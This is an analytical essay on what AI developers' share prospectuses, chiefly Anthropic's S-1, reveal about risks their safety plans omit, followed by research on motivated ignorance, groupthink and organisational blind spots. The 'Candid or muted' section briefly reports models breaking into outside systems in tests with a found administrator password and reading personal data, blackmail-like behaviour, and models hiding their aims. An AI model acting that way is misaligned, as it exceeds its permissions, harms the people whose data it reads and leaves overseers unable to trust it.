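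Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, describes how a drop in demand could lead Anthropic to default. Customers can cut their use of Claude quickly, but some of Anthropic's contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand. If Anthropic missed certain payments, it could be in default on other agreements too. Lenders could then demand early repayment, and Anthropic could lose access to the computers it runs on, which its misuse filters and monitoring presumably also need. This chain of events is almost a reverse stress test, but a real one would also cover what the company would do to prevent the default.

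The filing also contains good news that the safety documents leave out. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June (Parekh, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*). The money might not last long if sales collapsed, because five-year leases for Google's chips through Broadcom alone average about $32 billion a year, and Anthropic has several other large contracts. But during a six-month halt to training, the company could keep selling its existing models, so the cash would be a substantial cushion. A slow loss of customers to free models would be the greater threat. Anthropic could mention the cushion in one sentence of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

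**Regulation.** Zhou reports that Anthropic tells investors that restrictions like June's export order could recur, last longer or cover more models. It also warns that stricter rules in the West could help competitors in less regulated places develop and sell products faster. It has reported some of its own export-rule breaches to the government, and third parties have got around its controls.

A government can also hurt a developer by taking away its customers. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists the company's dispute with the Pentagon and possible nationalisation among the filing's political risks. In February President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow it to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A district court ruled largely for Anthropic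 in August, but in September an appeals panel upheld the company's designation as a supply-chain risk.

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) discloses the company's duty to weigh its public purpose against profit, so investors have notice that safety may affect its decisions. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) nevertheless concludes that Anthropic won't slow the frontier by itself. He writes that the company will let evaluators work inside it but expects the rest of its proposals to apply to the whole industry. Five weeks after the filing, however, Amodei announced a pause of at least six weeks that applied only to Anthropic.

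According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Nolan quotes the company's own warning that Claude performs a growing share of its research, "including our safety research", and that misaligned behaviour could undermine the work or plant weaknesses in future models.

In the roadmap, the same development is a reason for governments to consider slowing AI progress. Anthropic writes that automated research could make AI advance faster than governance or safety measures, and that "speed itself could become an important risk factor". By 15 January 2027 it will either propose ways to control the pace or explain why it hasn't. The two positions are compatible if a limit binds every serious competitor. The roadmap doesn't cover the case where Congress adopts a limit that binds only American companies.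 Anthropic would then face the commercial defeat it describes to investors, under a kind of rule it had helped to design.

Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models acting harmfully at scale without human involvement. Nolan also quotes its warning that insurers' capacity is limited. Anthropic tells shareholders this because their shares could become worthless, but anyone harmed would have at least as much interest in knowing it.

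### Candid or muted

Mills calls the filing "unusually candid", and the details support her. Anthropic discloses that four of its models got into real outside systems during tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed system settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic also reports that AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways resembling blackmail, and that its ability to measure alignment may decline as models get better at hiding their aims. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that the company admits its safeguards are incomplete and that people have got around them before.

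Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays the danger down "quite a lot". He objects that the filing treats most alignment problems as ordinary technical ones and mentions existential risk only briefly, in the passive voice. The passage ABC News quotes is indeed passive: "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". Amodei has publicly put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. An investor would learn far more from the chief executive's estimate than from a statement that unnamed people have concerns.

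Mills and Mowshowitz are judging different things. Anthropic is specific about what has already happened, which the law gives it little choice but to disclose, and much vaguer about how likely the worst outcomes are. Jay Ritter, a professor at the University of Florida who studies share offerings, points out in CBS News that companies going public commonly list a long and varied set of risks, so the length of Anthropic's list is weak evidence of candour. Better evidence is its admission that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. This casts doubt on the company's central promise, and a lawyer could have settled for blander wording.

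The filing is also more informative than the scaling policy about who holds power. One share, held by a company of the co-founders, will carry 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's approval is a weaker check on the marginal risk argument if people whose wealth depends on the company can overrule the trust.

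### What the other developers tell investors

OpenAI's prospectus isn't public yet. In June the company announced that it had submitted a confidential draft, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI submits confidential filing for IPO*. It announced this because it expected a leak, and said it hadn't decided when to go public. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that the company was valued at $852 billion at the time. In late October Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*, could still only predict what OpenAI's accounts would show, and Parekh wrote that the listing was expected in 2027.

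OpenAI has presumably already told the SEC how free models, government orders and its ten state lawsuits could damage it. It doesn't have to make this public until 15 days before it starts presenting its shares to investors, and it may publish its rewritten Preparedness Framework first. If it then warns investors about futures that the new framework omits, it will be hard to argue that nobody had thought of them.

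SpaceX, the parent of xAI, sold shares to the public in June. Its prospectus includes the agreement to supply Anthropic with computing capacity, which either side can cancel at short notice. If a halt left Anthropic with more capacity than it needed, SpaceX could therefore lose income within about three months. Investors can work this out from the prospectus, but xAI's safety framework does not indicate that SpaceX's income depends on a competitor's growth.

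Alphabet and Meta published their prospectuses long ago but must update their risk factors every year. In their annual reports for 2024, both heavily emphasize advertising, which brought in more than 75% of Alphabet's revenue. Both also warn that AI could expose them to lawsuits, new regulation and damage to their reputations.

Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that give away many of their models, both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu's prospectus reported revenue of about 191 million yuan in the first half of 2025 and a loss of about 2.4 billion, roughly 12 times its revenue. Most of the revenue came from installing models on customers' own systems, a service that a developer can charge for even when the model itself is free.

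The prospectuses also describe government action and lawsuits that had already begun. In January 2025, the United States put Zhipu on its Entity List, restricting the company's access to American technology. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery had sued MiniMax over copyright. Hong Kong's rules require a company to state whether it has enough working capital for at least the next 12 months, a useful disclosure that American risk factors lack. An AI developer could adapt that statement to safety by confirming each year that it could pay for its promised safeguards for 12 months without new revenue.

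### The same futures in different documents

Under the tests for a blind spot, a future counts as plausible if the company warns of it elsewhere. Anthropic has now warned of government orders, uninsurable harm and, at least where copying is the cause, cheaper rivals. It can no longer call these too far-fetched to include in its safety documents. But moving the warnings from the prospectus into the scaling policy would raise its grades only from "omitted" to "mentioned", because a warning doesn't include a response.

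| Future | Safety frameworks and roadmaps | Prospectuses | Statements to lawmakers and the public | Apparently missing everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free models match paid ones | No plan | Anthropic: copying could produce cheaper rivals | Anthropic: control chips, stop distillation, test all capable models | Which safeguards a shrinking company would fund first |
| Government orders a halt | No plan for an order; Anthropic will propose ways to control the pace | Anthropic: June's order could recur, last longer or cover more models | Leaders and staff of several developers: build the tools for a joint slowdown | How a company would keep its filters up to date during a ban on training |
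| Liability for serious harm | No plan | Anthropic: the whole insurance industry may be too small | OpenAI backed a shield from liability in Illinois; Anthropic opposed it | Who would pay victims once the company's money ran out |

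## Motivated ignorance and how it is measured

A company can know that a danger exists, and even warn investors about it, without working out what it would do if the danger arrived. One possible reason is motivated ignorance, which means avoiding or ignoring information one could easily get, because knowing it would be unwelcome or damaging. For example, a manager who suspects that a product is failing might never open the sales report.

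To isolate the motive, psychologists and economists have designed experiments in which the information is free, so expense can't explain why people choose not to look at it.

### Near relatives of motivated ignorance

The manager's case shows how motivated ignorance differs from other reasons for not knowing something or not saying it.

| Behaviour | What happens with the sales report |
|---|---|
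| Plain ignorance | The manager has no idea that the report exists |
| Rational inattention | The report would take a week to compile and probably wouldn't change any decision |
| Motivated ignorance | The report is on the desk, but reading it might mean having to cut jobs |
| Self-deception | The manager reads it and decides that the weather explains everything |
| Secrecy | The manager reads it, understands it and tells nobody |
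| Lying | The manager reads it and says that sales are up |

Rational inattention, a term from the economist Christopher Sims, is the concept most easily confused with motivated ignorance. A rationally inattentive manager skips a report to save time and effort and would read it if it were free and short, while a manager with a motive would still leave it unread to avoid the consequences of knowing what it says. People can also avoid looking at information in plain view, which *Willful inattention* (2025) treats as a related problem with a different remedy. Measures that draw people's attention to information may discourage them from seeking it out, and vice versa.

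*Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) describes experiments that isolate two of the other behaviours. In one experiment on secrecy, readers of the German newspaper *Die Welt* knew whether they had €1,000 or €3,000 to divide with a stranger. When the stranger couldn't find out which sum it was, 7.6% of those with €3,000 hid the larger sum by giving exactly €500, as if they were splitting €1,000 equally. Only 2.6% gave €500 when the stranger would know the sum.

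In an experiment on self-deception by the economist James Konow, everyone stuffed ten envelopes, but some people earned more credit per envelope for arbitrary reasons. When those with the higher credit divided the joint earnings, they kept 59% on average. Konow then asked them to divide money between two strangers in the same positions, with none of their own at stake, and they still favoured the one with the higher credit. People who had never had their own money at stake split it equally. Some of the first group had apparently persuaded themselves that the arbitrary credit was deserved.

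Researchers use several names for motivated ignorance. Ralph Hertwig and Christoph Engel define deliberate ignorance as a conscious choice not to seek or use information. Their term includes harmless cases, such as an orchestra that auditions players behind a screen to avoid bias. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein call something information avoidance only if people know the information is available and would avoid it even if it were free. The sociologist Linsey McGoey uses strategic ignorance for the ways people and institutions exploit the unknown, often to escape liability. That can include keeping other people uninformed. Stephan Lewandowsky's chapter in *Deliberate Ignorance*, for example, examines the case for invading Iraq in 2003 as deliberately constructed ignorance.

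*Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) uses these terms interchangeably. But when judging a company, it matters whether its executives avoided learning an answer or knew it and kept it from others.

### The wiggle room experiment

The best-known experiment, in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), adapted the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money both players get. The players were anonymous and played together only once. The decider chose between two options, A and B, in one of two games.

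| Game | Option A: decider / other person | Option B: decider / other person |
|---|---|---|
| Interests conflict | $6 / $1 | $5 / $5 |
| Interests agree | $6 / $5 | $5 / $1 |

In the baseline condition, deciders played the first game and could see all the payoffs. Of these deciders, 74% chose B, which cost them $1 and gave the other person an extra $4.

In the hidden information condition, deciders saw their own payoffs but not the other person's. They knew that the two games were equally likely and that they could click a button, for free, to find out which one they were playing. Clicking would have helped anyone who wanted the fair result, but 44% didn't click. Of those, 86% chose A, accepting an even chance that the other person would get only $1. Among the deciders who clicked and found that interests conflicted, only 25% chose A. Among everyone playing the game with conflicting interests,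 whether or not they had clicked, the share choosing the fair option fell from 74% to 37%.

Two other conditions made it harder for the other person to know who was responsible. In the first, a computer would choose at random if the decider took too long, and 7 of 29 deciders ran out of time. In the second, several people decided together, and the other person got the fair result if at least one of them chose it. Dana, Weber and Kuang found significantly less generosity in these conditions too. They concluded that many people act fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

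Their result rules out the idea that people care only about how the money ends up divided, because such people would always look. It doesn't establish why people avoid looking. Spiekermann suggests that some deciders may sincerely believe fairness demands a sacrifice only when they are certain it will help. These deciders would be following a lenient rule and would need no excuse.

In *What's moral wiggle room?*, Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024) add that the original paper moves between several explanations without separating them. They distinguish fear of looking bad to others, a change in what seems socially acceptable, and the guilt people expect to feel. They also think the condition with several deciders measures something else, because the recipient can tell from a selfish result that everyone chose selfishly. Generosity may have fallen in that condition because each decider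 felt less responsible.

### What later studies found

In a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Larson and Capra (2009) tested whether the button itself had caused the result. Clicking took slight effort and delayed payment, and people often feel less guilty about failing to act than about acting. Larson and Capra replaced the button with two folders, one that revealed the other person's payoffs and one that didn't. Deciders had to open one, so both choices took the same effort and time. The experimenters also couldn't tell who had chosen what.

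The study had 54 students, half of them deciders. Even so, 53% still chose not to know, and all of them took the selfish option. Fair choices fell from 78% with full information to 22% in the conflicting game with hidden information. Most of the deciders who looked and found a conflict were also selfish, unlike in the original, but the groups were too small for that difference to mean much.

The largest summary is *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis that pools earlier studies, covering 56 separate effects and 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. It found that 40% of people avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could choose whether to see the information than when they received it automatically, a fall from 55% to 39% according to Vu.

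The share of people who avoid the information has therefore held up much better than the original estimate of how much generosity falls. Dana, Weber and Kuang found that generosity fell by 37 points, more than twice the pooled figure. *Guilt drives prosociality*, by Molho, Soraperra and colleagues, reports an experiment with 7,978 people in 20 countries, in which it fell by about 20 points on average. People more prone to guilt were more generous overall but also changed their behaviour more when they could avoid the information. It made almost no difference whether strangers could see the decisions, which suggests that people were mostly protecting their opinion of themselves.

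The rate of ignorance also varies widely. Grossman and Hua found that it ranged from 16% to 73% across 14 published studies using the original game, with a median of 44%. Small changes in design can have large effects. In one study, ignorance fell sharply when people had to choose actively between knowing and not knowing, and fell further when they had to ask not to know. Some experiments in Norway, and others involving donations or trust, found no effect.

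Sensitivity to defaults supports another explanation, that many participants weren't paying attention. The strongest evidence for this, cited in Vu and Molho's 2025 review *Reluctant altruism*, comes from Christine Exley and Judd Kessler, who found that people skipped information about others' payoffs even when their choice didn't affect their own earnings. These participants had no selfish choice to excuse, so at least some of the ignorance in these games isn't motivated.

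Vu and colleagues tested for a motive by comparing people who chose to see the information with people who received it automatically. If ignorance were random inattention, both groups should have been equally generous, but those who chose to see it were about 7 points more generous. That fits the idea that selfish people are more likely to avoid the information, though attentive people might be more generous for some other reason.

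These figures allow a rough estimate of how much ignorance changes behaviour. If 100 people all received the information, about 55 would give. When they can choose, about 60 look, and if 62% of them give, they account for 37 of the 55. The other 18 must be among the 40 who don't look, so nearly half of those who avoid the information would have given if they had been told. The estimate assumes that the averages come from comparable groups, but it suggests that ignorance reduces giving as well as sparing selfish people some discomfort.

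Grossman and Hua also report that people readily override a default of ignorance once ignorance no longer excuses a selfish choice, which inattentive people would have no reason to do. The most plausible reading is that both inattention and the desire for an excuse keep people ignorant, in proportions that depend on the setting.

### How denial spreads through a group

People avoid bad news about their own future as well as information about harm to others, as in the wiggle room game. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) cites experiments in which people responded less to bad news than to good news about their intelligence ranking, and in which a significant share paid not to learn their exact rank. He then asks when this tendency would spread through a group. The psychologist Irving Janis coined "groupthink" in 1972 to describe disastrous decisions, such as the Bay of Pigs invasion, in which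 a close-knit group ignored warnings.

Bénabou's model works as follows:

1. Members of a group are working on a joint project. Each chooses whether to continue, which takes effort, or to stop. Everyone's payoff depends partly on their own choice and partly on the choices of the others.
2. All of them receive the same news about the project, good or bad. Nobody has private information, so nobody can be following a better-informed colleague.
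3. After bad news, each member can accept it and stop, or deny it and carry on.
4. Later, the project's true value determines what everyone receives.

Denial is tempting because people care about how the future feels while they wait for it. Leaving out the discounting of later payoffs, a member's gain from denial is:

*gain = s × (hoped-for payoff − true payoff) − (effort + the damage to oneself from one's own mistake + the cost of suppressing the news)*

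The parameter *s* is the weight members put on their feelings about the future. If it is zero, they never benefit from denial. The benefit they can hope for is limited, because members who know they usually ignore bad news can't fully trust their own optimism.

Whether denial spreads through a group depends on how colleagues' denial affects each member's real prospects. If continuing a failing project is worse for the group than stopping, colleagues who deny the bad news worsen everyone's prospects. The truth then hurts more to face, which makes denial more attractive and therefore contagious. If continuing is still better for the group than stopping, colleagues who carry on improve everyone's prospects. Members then have less reason to avoid the truth, so denial is self-limiting.

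Bénabou's examples come from banking. Ordinary mortgages usually remain profitable in a mild recession, so an over-optimistic colleague still does some good. But a bank accumulating risky mortgage securities could face ruin if the market fell, and each colleague who kept buying them would deepen the losses.

Suppose a project is worth 10 to each member if the news is good and everyone continues, and −10 if the news is bad and everyone continues. Good news has a 90% chance. A tenth of each member's payoff depends on their own choice and the rest on the others'. Effort costs 0.5, suppressing the news costs nothing, and *s* is 0.1. After bad news, a member's position is:

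| | All the others accept the news | All the others deny it |
|---|---|---|
| True payoff if this member stops | 0 | −9 |
| Hoped-for payoff if this member denies the news | 10 | 8 |
| Value of feeling better | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Effort plus damage to oneself | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Gain from denial | −0.5 | +0.2 |

The hoped-for payoff is only 8 in the second column because a member of a group that always denies bad news knows there is a 10% chance the optimism is wrong. Even so, denial is now the better choice for that member. The same people would stay realistic and lose nothing if they were all realists, but would stay in denial and lose 10.5 each if they were all in denial.

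Both outcomes can be stable only if the members depend on each other enough. With *q* for the probability of good news, *H* and *L* for the project's value after good and bad news, and *d* for the share of a member's payoff that depends on the others, Bénabou's condition is:

**(1 − *q*) × (*H* − *L*) < *d* × (−*L*)**

The right side is the harm that others' denial does to each member. The left side reflects how appealing it would be to believe the good news regardless of what the others do. In the example, the left side is 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the right side is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the condition holds. If only a tenth of each member's payoff depended on the others, the right side would be 1, and realism and denial would no longer both be possible outcomes for the group. For both to be possible, the weight on feelings must also be between about 0.09 and 0.15 in this example. Everyone faces the bad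 news if the weight is lower and denies it if the weight is higher.

It follows that collective denial should be most common where members have much of their wealth or reputation tied up in the group and can't easily leave. It should also be common in ventures with new and complex technology that usually pay off but occasionally end in disaster. Subordinates can be expected to copy their leaders' attitude to bad news, because leaders' mistakes affect subordinates more than subordinates' mistakes affect leaders. In a tightly bound group, worse news can push realists into denial instead of making everyone face the problem.

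Strictly speaking, this version of the model describes self-deception, since the members have already received the news. In Bénabou's second version, people prefer to learn outcomes late and can choose whether to find out. Ignorance then spreads if one person's uninformed choices increase the risks that others bear. He also explains that a sensible organisation would protect dissenters in advance, because once bad news arrives, everyone may want to silence the person who brings it.

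### What would show it in a group

Courts have long had to decide whether someone avoided the truth on purpose, which American law calls wilful blindness. The Supreme Court set out the test for it in *Global-Tech v. SEB* in 2011. A subsidiary of Global-Tech had bought a deep fryer in Hong Kong that was made by the French company SEB and carried no American patent markings. The subsidiary copied everything but the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's.

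The Court held that a company is liable for encouraging others to infringe a patent only if it knows that they are infringing, but that wilful blindness counts as knowledge. Wilful blindness requires that the defendant believe a fact is highly likely to exist, and that it take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Carelessness isn't enough, and neither is recklessness, which means going ahead despite a known and unjustified risk. Withholding information from the lawyer helped to satisfy the second requirement.

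Most deciders in the wiggle room experiment would probably be innocent under this test, because they knew only that there was an even chance of a conflict, and most of them just didn't press a button. The legal standard is stricter than the psychological one, as it should be when a finding leads to damages or prison. Ordinary people seem to consider more than the Court's two questions when they assign blame. *A framework for blaming willful ignorance* (2025) proposes that their judgements depend on what the person knew or suspected, what would have happened otherwise, and what the avoidance suggests about the person.

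Evidence that a group was motivated to stay ignorant would need to show most of the following:

- members had a cheap way to find out and knew about it;
- some of them suspected that the answer would be unwelcome;
- they investigated other questions that cost as much but had harmless answers;
- they looked more readily when the answer no longer threatened them, or when ignorance stopped being an excuse;
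- nobody in the group already had the answer in a private file.

A single unasked question is weak evidence of motivated ignorance, since the group may just be busy. The comparisons in the third and fourth points are the most useful, because a group that is merely busy should neglect welcome and unwelcome questions alike.

Groups also rarely decide once and for all whether to know something. *Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations* (2022) treats wilful ignorance as a process that changes over time, with much ambiguity about what anyone knows. A group might drop a subject at an early meeting for an innocent reason, then avoid it at a later one because the answer had become dangerous. Investigators would therefore need dated documents, and would have to rule out routines that keep a question from coming up even though nobody wants to avoid it.

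Another test, which follows from Bénabou's model, compares people who have a stake in an answer with similar people who don't. In a study he cites of the American housing bubble, mid-level managers in mortgage securitisation were more likely than property lawyers or financial analysts covering other industries to buy a house at the peak, and were slower to sell as prices fell. They were risking their own money, so it is hard to argue that they foresaw the crash and were cynically passing the losses to others. But optimists about housing may have been more likely to choose that career, in which case the job didn't cause the belief.

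### From small sums to firms

An obvious objection is that students giving up a dollar in an anonymous game are weak evidence of how companies make decisions worth billions. A company can lose far more by missing a danger, so it has more reason to look. The student makes one decision in a few minutes, while a company employs auditors, lawyers and analysts to find unwelcome facts, and competitors, journalists and short sellers may publish whatever it misses.

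Higher stakes could also strengthen the motive. Executives whose savings and reputations depend on a plan have much more to fear from an answer than someone who might lose $1. The employees who would have to look for a mistake aren't necessarily the people it would hurt. High stakes didn't make Enron's employees look harder, or at least didn't make them act on what they saw. Bénabou notes that they had on average 58% of their pension portfolios in the company's stock, and that most never moved out of it, although they could have at almost any time.

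People often behave the same way outside the laboratory. Vu and Molho describe a recycling machine that let people donate their bottle deposits to charity, after which fewer people recycled. Shoppers avoided an entrance where they could see fundraisers. Research that Bénabou cites found that many more investors check their portfolios online on days when the market is up than on days when it is down. Expertise and real money don't remove the bias. Professional fund managers traded more confidently after a good year but showed no matching loss of confidence after a bad one, and their later results suffered for it.

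These are still mostly studies of individuals. Bénabou wrote that no one had yet formally studied motivated thinking across a whole firm or market, and relied on case studies and official investigations of organisations such as NASA and Enron. Investigators choose such cases because they ended in disaster, and rarely report on companies that ignored a warning and came to no harm. Reher, Götz and Gross (2025) argue in *Blind spots* that wilful ignorance depends heavily on social influences and norms, but say that researchers don't yet understand these well. Vu and Molho want studies that compare people's choices in an experiment with their behaviour elsewhere.

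The wiggle room experiments are a reasonable guide to whether a firm might avoid learning how its products hurt outsiders, because in both cases ignorance excuses a profitable choice. They are a poorer guide to whether it would avoid studying its own collapse, because the firm itself would bear much of the harm. Bénabou's model and the research on investors, fund managers and people who would pay not to know their rank are closer to that case.

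## How organisations leave threats out of their plans

An organisation can leave a threat out of its plans even if nobody there wants to avoid the subject. The people who know about the threat may not be the ones who write the plan. The plan may exist mainly to satisfy outsiders, or managers may consider only what their best customers want. Sociologists and management researchers have described several such mechanisms. Polaroid, Exxon and Shell are good cases for testing them because outsiders later learned a lot about what people in those companies knew.

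### Policies written for outsiders

Decoupling is a gap between an organisation's formal policies and what it does. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explain it in roughly five steps:

1. Laws, professions and public opinion establish what a responsible organisation should have, such as a safety policy.
2. Organisations that adopt one gain legitimacy and resources, whether or not the policy works.
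3. The policy gets in the way of daily work, because general rules fit particular cases badly and different audiences want incompatible things.
4. Close inspection would expose the conflict, so managers delegate to professionals, keep goals vague and avoid measuring results.
5. Everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith, and the work continues.

Hospitals, for example, try to ignore information about cure rates, and schools play down measures of achievement. Meyer and Rowan call this good faith "in no way fraudulent", because employees often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. They expect more decoupling where results are hard to judge, as in research and development units. An AI developer can count its revenue but not the disasters its safeguards prevented, so its safety work should be more prone to decoupling than its sales.

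Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues found decoupling in technology companies. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), they interviewed employees whose job was to bring ethical principles into AI products. These employees struggled to get attention amid product launches and to show results in companies that reward what they can measure. But the study came out before the first frontier safety framework, and the frameworks have sometimes had real effects, such as OpenAI's pause in August 2026, which delayed its work and cost it money.

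Meyer and Rowan support their theory with examples rather than measurements, and almost any gap between policy and practice can look like decoupling, including one caused by incompetence or a lack of money. The theory is also better at explaining why a company ignores a plan than why it never wrote one. But it suggests an innocent reason for a missing plan. If companies write safety policies to match what outsiders expect, they will tend to leave out whatever outsiders don't ask about. No law or major rating calls for developers to explain how they would pay for safeguards without revenue, so a company could follow the standard pattern and omit the subject without anyone deciding to.

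### Plans for disasters nobody has experienced

In *Mission Improbable*, the sociologist Lee Clarke calls plans that would have no chance of working "fantasy documents", and argues that they mainly reassure the organisation and the public that someone is in control. A company wants to run something dangerous, and regulators ask how it would handle the worst accident. Nobody has handled one before, so the planners extrapolate from smaller accidents. The regulators accept the plan because they have nothing better, and the dangerous activity goes ahead.

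Clarke's examples include the oil industry's plans for a large spill in Prince William Sound, Alaska. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground there in 1989, the barge that was supposed to carry the clean-up equipment was under repair. The equipment took more than twice the planned five hours to arrive.

Clarke and Perrow studied the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, New York. The county refused to help with an evacuation, so the power company planned to have its own employees direct traffic. The plant never opened commercially. Clarke and Perrow argue that organisations use unrealistic plans to justify ever more complex systems to themselves and others, and that this helps explain why they learn so little. Thomas Birkland extended the idea to reports written after disasters. According to the abstract reproduced in Hudson's *Fantasy documents*, such reports often serve to prove that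 someone in authority has done something, and are not really about the causes.

A good test of whether a plan is a fantasy is whether the organisation has practised it and paid for the equipment. This is better than judging the plan after it has failed, when it is easy to call it a fantasy, or by whether it reassures people, since useful plans can do that too. Anthropic's work on its weapons filters passes the test because the company built a system to attack them and compared that system with human attackers. Clarke's theory can't explain why developers publish no plan for a collapse in sales, but it suggests that a regulator who demanded one might get a fantasy unless the rule also required money in reserve or a rehearsal.

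### Warnings that weaken on the way up

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after rubber seals called O-rings failed in a booster rocket. The official inquiry and the press concluded that NASA managers, under pressure to keep to a schedule, had knowingly overridden engineers' objections. The sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected that account in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. A piece of the same title by Psych Safety describes the research behind the book as a ten-year historical ethnography.

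One of her explanations is structural secrecy, which means that the way an organisation divides its work keeps people from seeing the whole danger. Each team knows its own part in detail but passes a shorter account up to managers with less time and less technical knowledge. By the time the account reaches the top, a serious doubt may have become a line about an acceptable risk. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary from an American health agency, adds that secrecy within teams made the problem worse at NASA.

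The other explanation is what Vaughan calls the normalisation of deviance. Engineers had seen damage to the O-rings on earlier flights and added heat-resistant putty as an extra seal. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that NASA came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept returning safely. When engineers warned about cold weather before Challenger's last launch, they didn't have enough data to persuade the managers.

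That last warning did reach managers, so structural secrecy can't be the whole explanation. Vaughan attributes their dismissal of it to the normalisation of deviance, though schedule pressure may have mattered more than she allows. The loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 seems to fit her theory, since NASA had grown used to foam striking the wing. But the accident report's comparison with *Challenger* isn't independent confirmation, because Vaughan largely wrote that chapter, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006).

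The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in a December 2025 essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He argues that companies increasingly trust what their models produce, and mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. He relies on examples and public product information, without inside access to the companies, so he can document their risky practice better than their reasons for it.

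Because of structural secrecy, a developer's staff could also write documents that are each accurate but that nobody compares. Lawyers and accountants know how large its computing contracts are, while safety researchers know which safeguards it has promised. This explanation is less convincing at Anthropic, where the chief executive normally approves the risk reports and American law requires him to sign the registration statement for the share sale.

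### How fear and customers narrow a company's attention

Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed in 1981 that organisations become rigid under threat. According to Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, when vital interests are threatened, people take in less information from fewer sources, and fewer, more senior people make the decisions. Both changes push the organisation towards the response it knows best, which may work against a familiar threat but can be disastrous against a new one.

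The original paper reviewed existing research and had no new data. Amabile and Conti (1999) later applied the theory to a large technology company that was cutting jobs. Employees reported less creativity and less support for it during the cuts, with a modest recovery afterwards. Clark Gilbert's 2005 study of American newspapers complicates the theory, because newspapers that saw the internet as a threat spent more on it even as their habits became more rigid, and they ran their websites much like printed papers. DeBode and Mazzei (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, reviewed the research since 1981 and still asked for clearer answers about which threats cause rigidity and under what conditions.

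Threat rigidity is a poor explanation for gaps in documents that developers wrote while their sales were growing fast. It is more useful for predicting what they would do in a slump. Executives would consult fewer people and fall back on what they know, which for most developers is training the next model. They would probably be worse than they are now at deciding which safeguards to keep, so it would help to decide in advance.

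Clayton Christensen's theory, by contrast, applies to companies that are doing well. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), he describes how good management can lead a successful company to neglect a new product:

1. The company's best customers want a better version of what they already buy.
2. The new product is worse by their standards and earns less, though it suits a small group of other buyers.
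3. Middle managers choose which proposals to send upwards, and they favour those with certain sales.
4. A newcomer sells the new product to the small market and improves it until the big customers want it too.

Clayton Christensen's main evidence came from disk drives. In the mid-1980s, engineers at Seagate built working 3.5-inch drives. The company's main customers, desktop computer makers, preferred larger drives with more capacity, so Seagate shelved the project. Conner Peripherals sold small drives to makers of portable computers and soon became a major competitor.

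Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested the theory in 2015 by asking experts about 77 of Christensen's own examples. Only seven matched all four of the theory's main elements. Even so, the third step could apply to AI developers whatever happens in the wider market. A business customer may well ask for a more capable model or a stronger filter, but it has little reason to ask who would guard the weights if the developer ran out of money. An employee who proposed working on that question could not justify the work by citing a sale.

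### Polaroid kept looking for something to sell with the camera

Polaroid made instant cameras and earned its money from the film. Its sales grew by 23% a year from the late 1940s to the late 1970s, according to teaching slides by Davies, a lecturer at MIT. Digital cameras threatened this business because they need no film.

Polaroid saw the shift to digital imaging coming. *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000) describes how the company set up an electronic imaging group in 1981 and was spending 42% of its research budget on digital imaging by 1989. It had a working prototype of a good digital camera in 1992 but didn't start selling one until 1996, when it already faced many competitors. It went bankrupt in 2001.

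Senior managers had accepted the technology but not the loss of film sales. They compared their business to selling razors cheaply and making money on the blades, and kept looking for digital products that would work the same way. One manager told Tripsas and Gavetti that "we make money with the film". Harvard Digital Data Design Institute's *Polaroid* also cites the influence of Polavision, an instant home-movie system that failed in the late 1970s.

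Structural secrecy is an unlikely cause, since senior managers knew about the research and paid for it. Christensen's account fits only partly. Film was more profitable, but Polaroid thought it had little need for conventional market research, so it can hardly have listened too closely to its customers. Tripsas and Gavetti emphasise the managers' beliefs, which decades of success had confirmed. Motivated ignorance is also possible, because the managers could easily have asked how Polaroid would survive without film, and the likely answer was unwelcome. But they may have honestly believed that they had already answered the question.

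An AI developer could make the same mistake by studying open-weight models closely but assuming that customers will always pay for access to better ones, and so never planning for the loss of that income.

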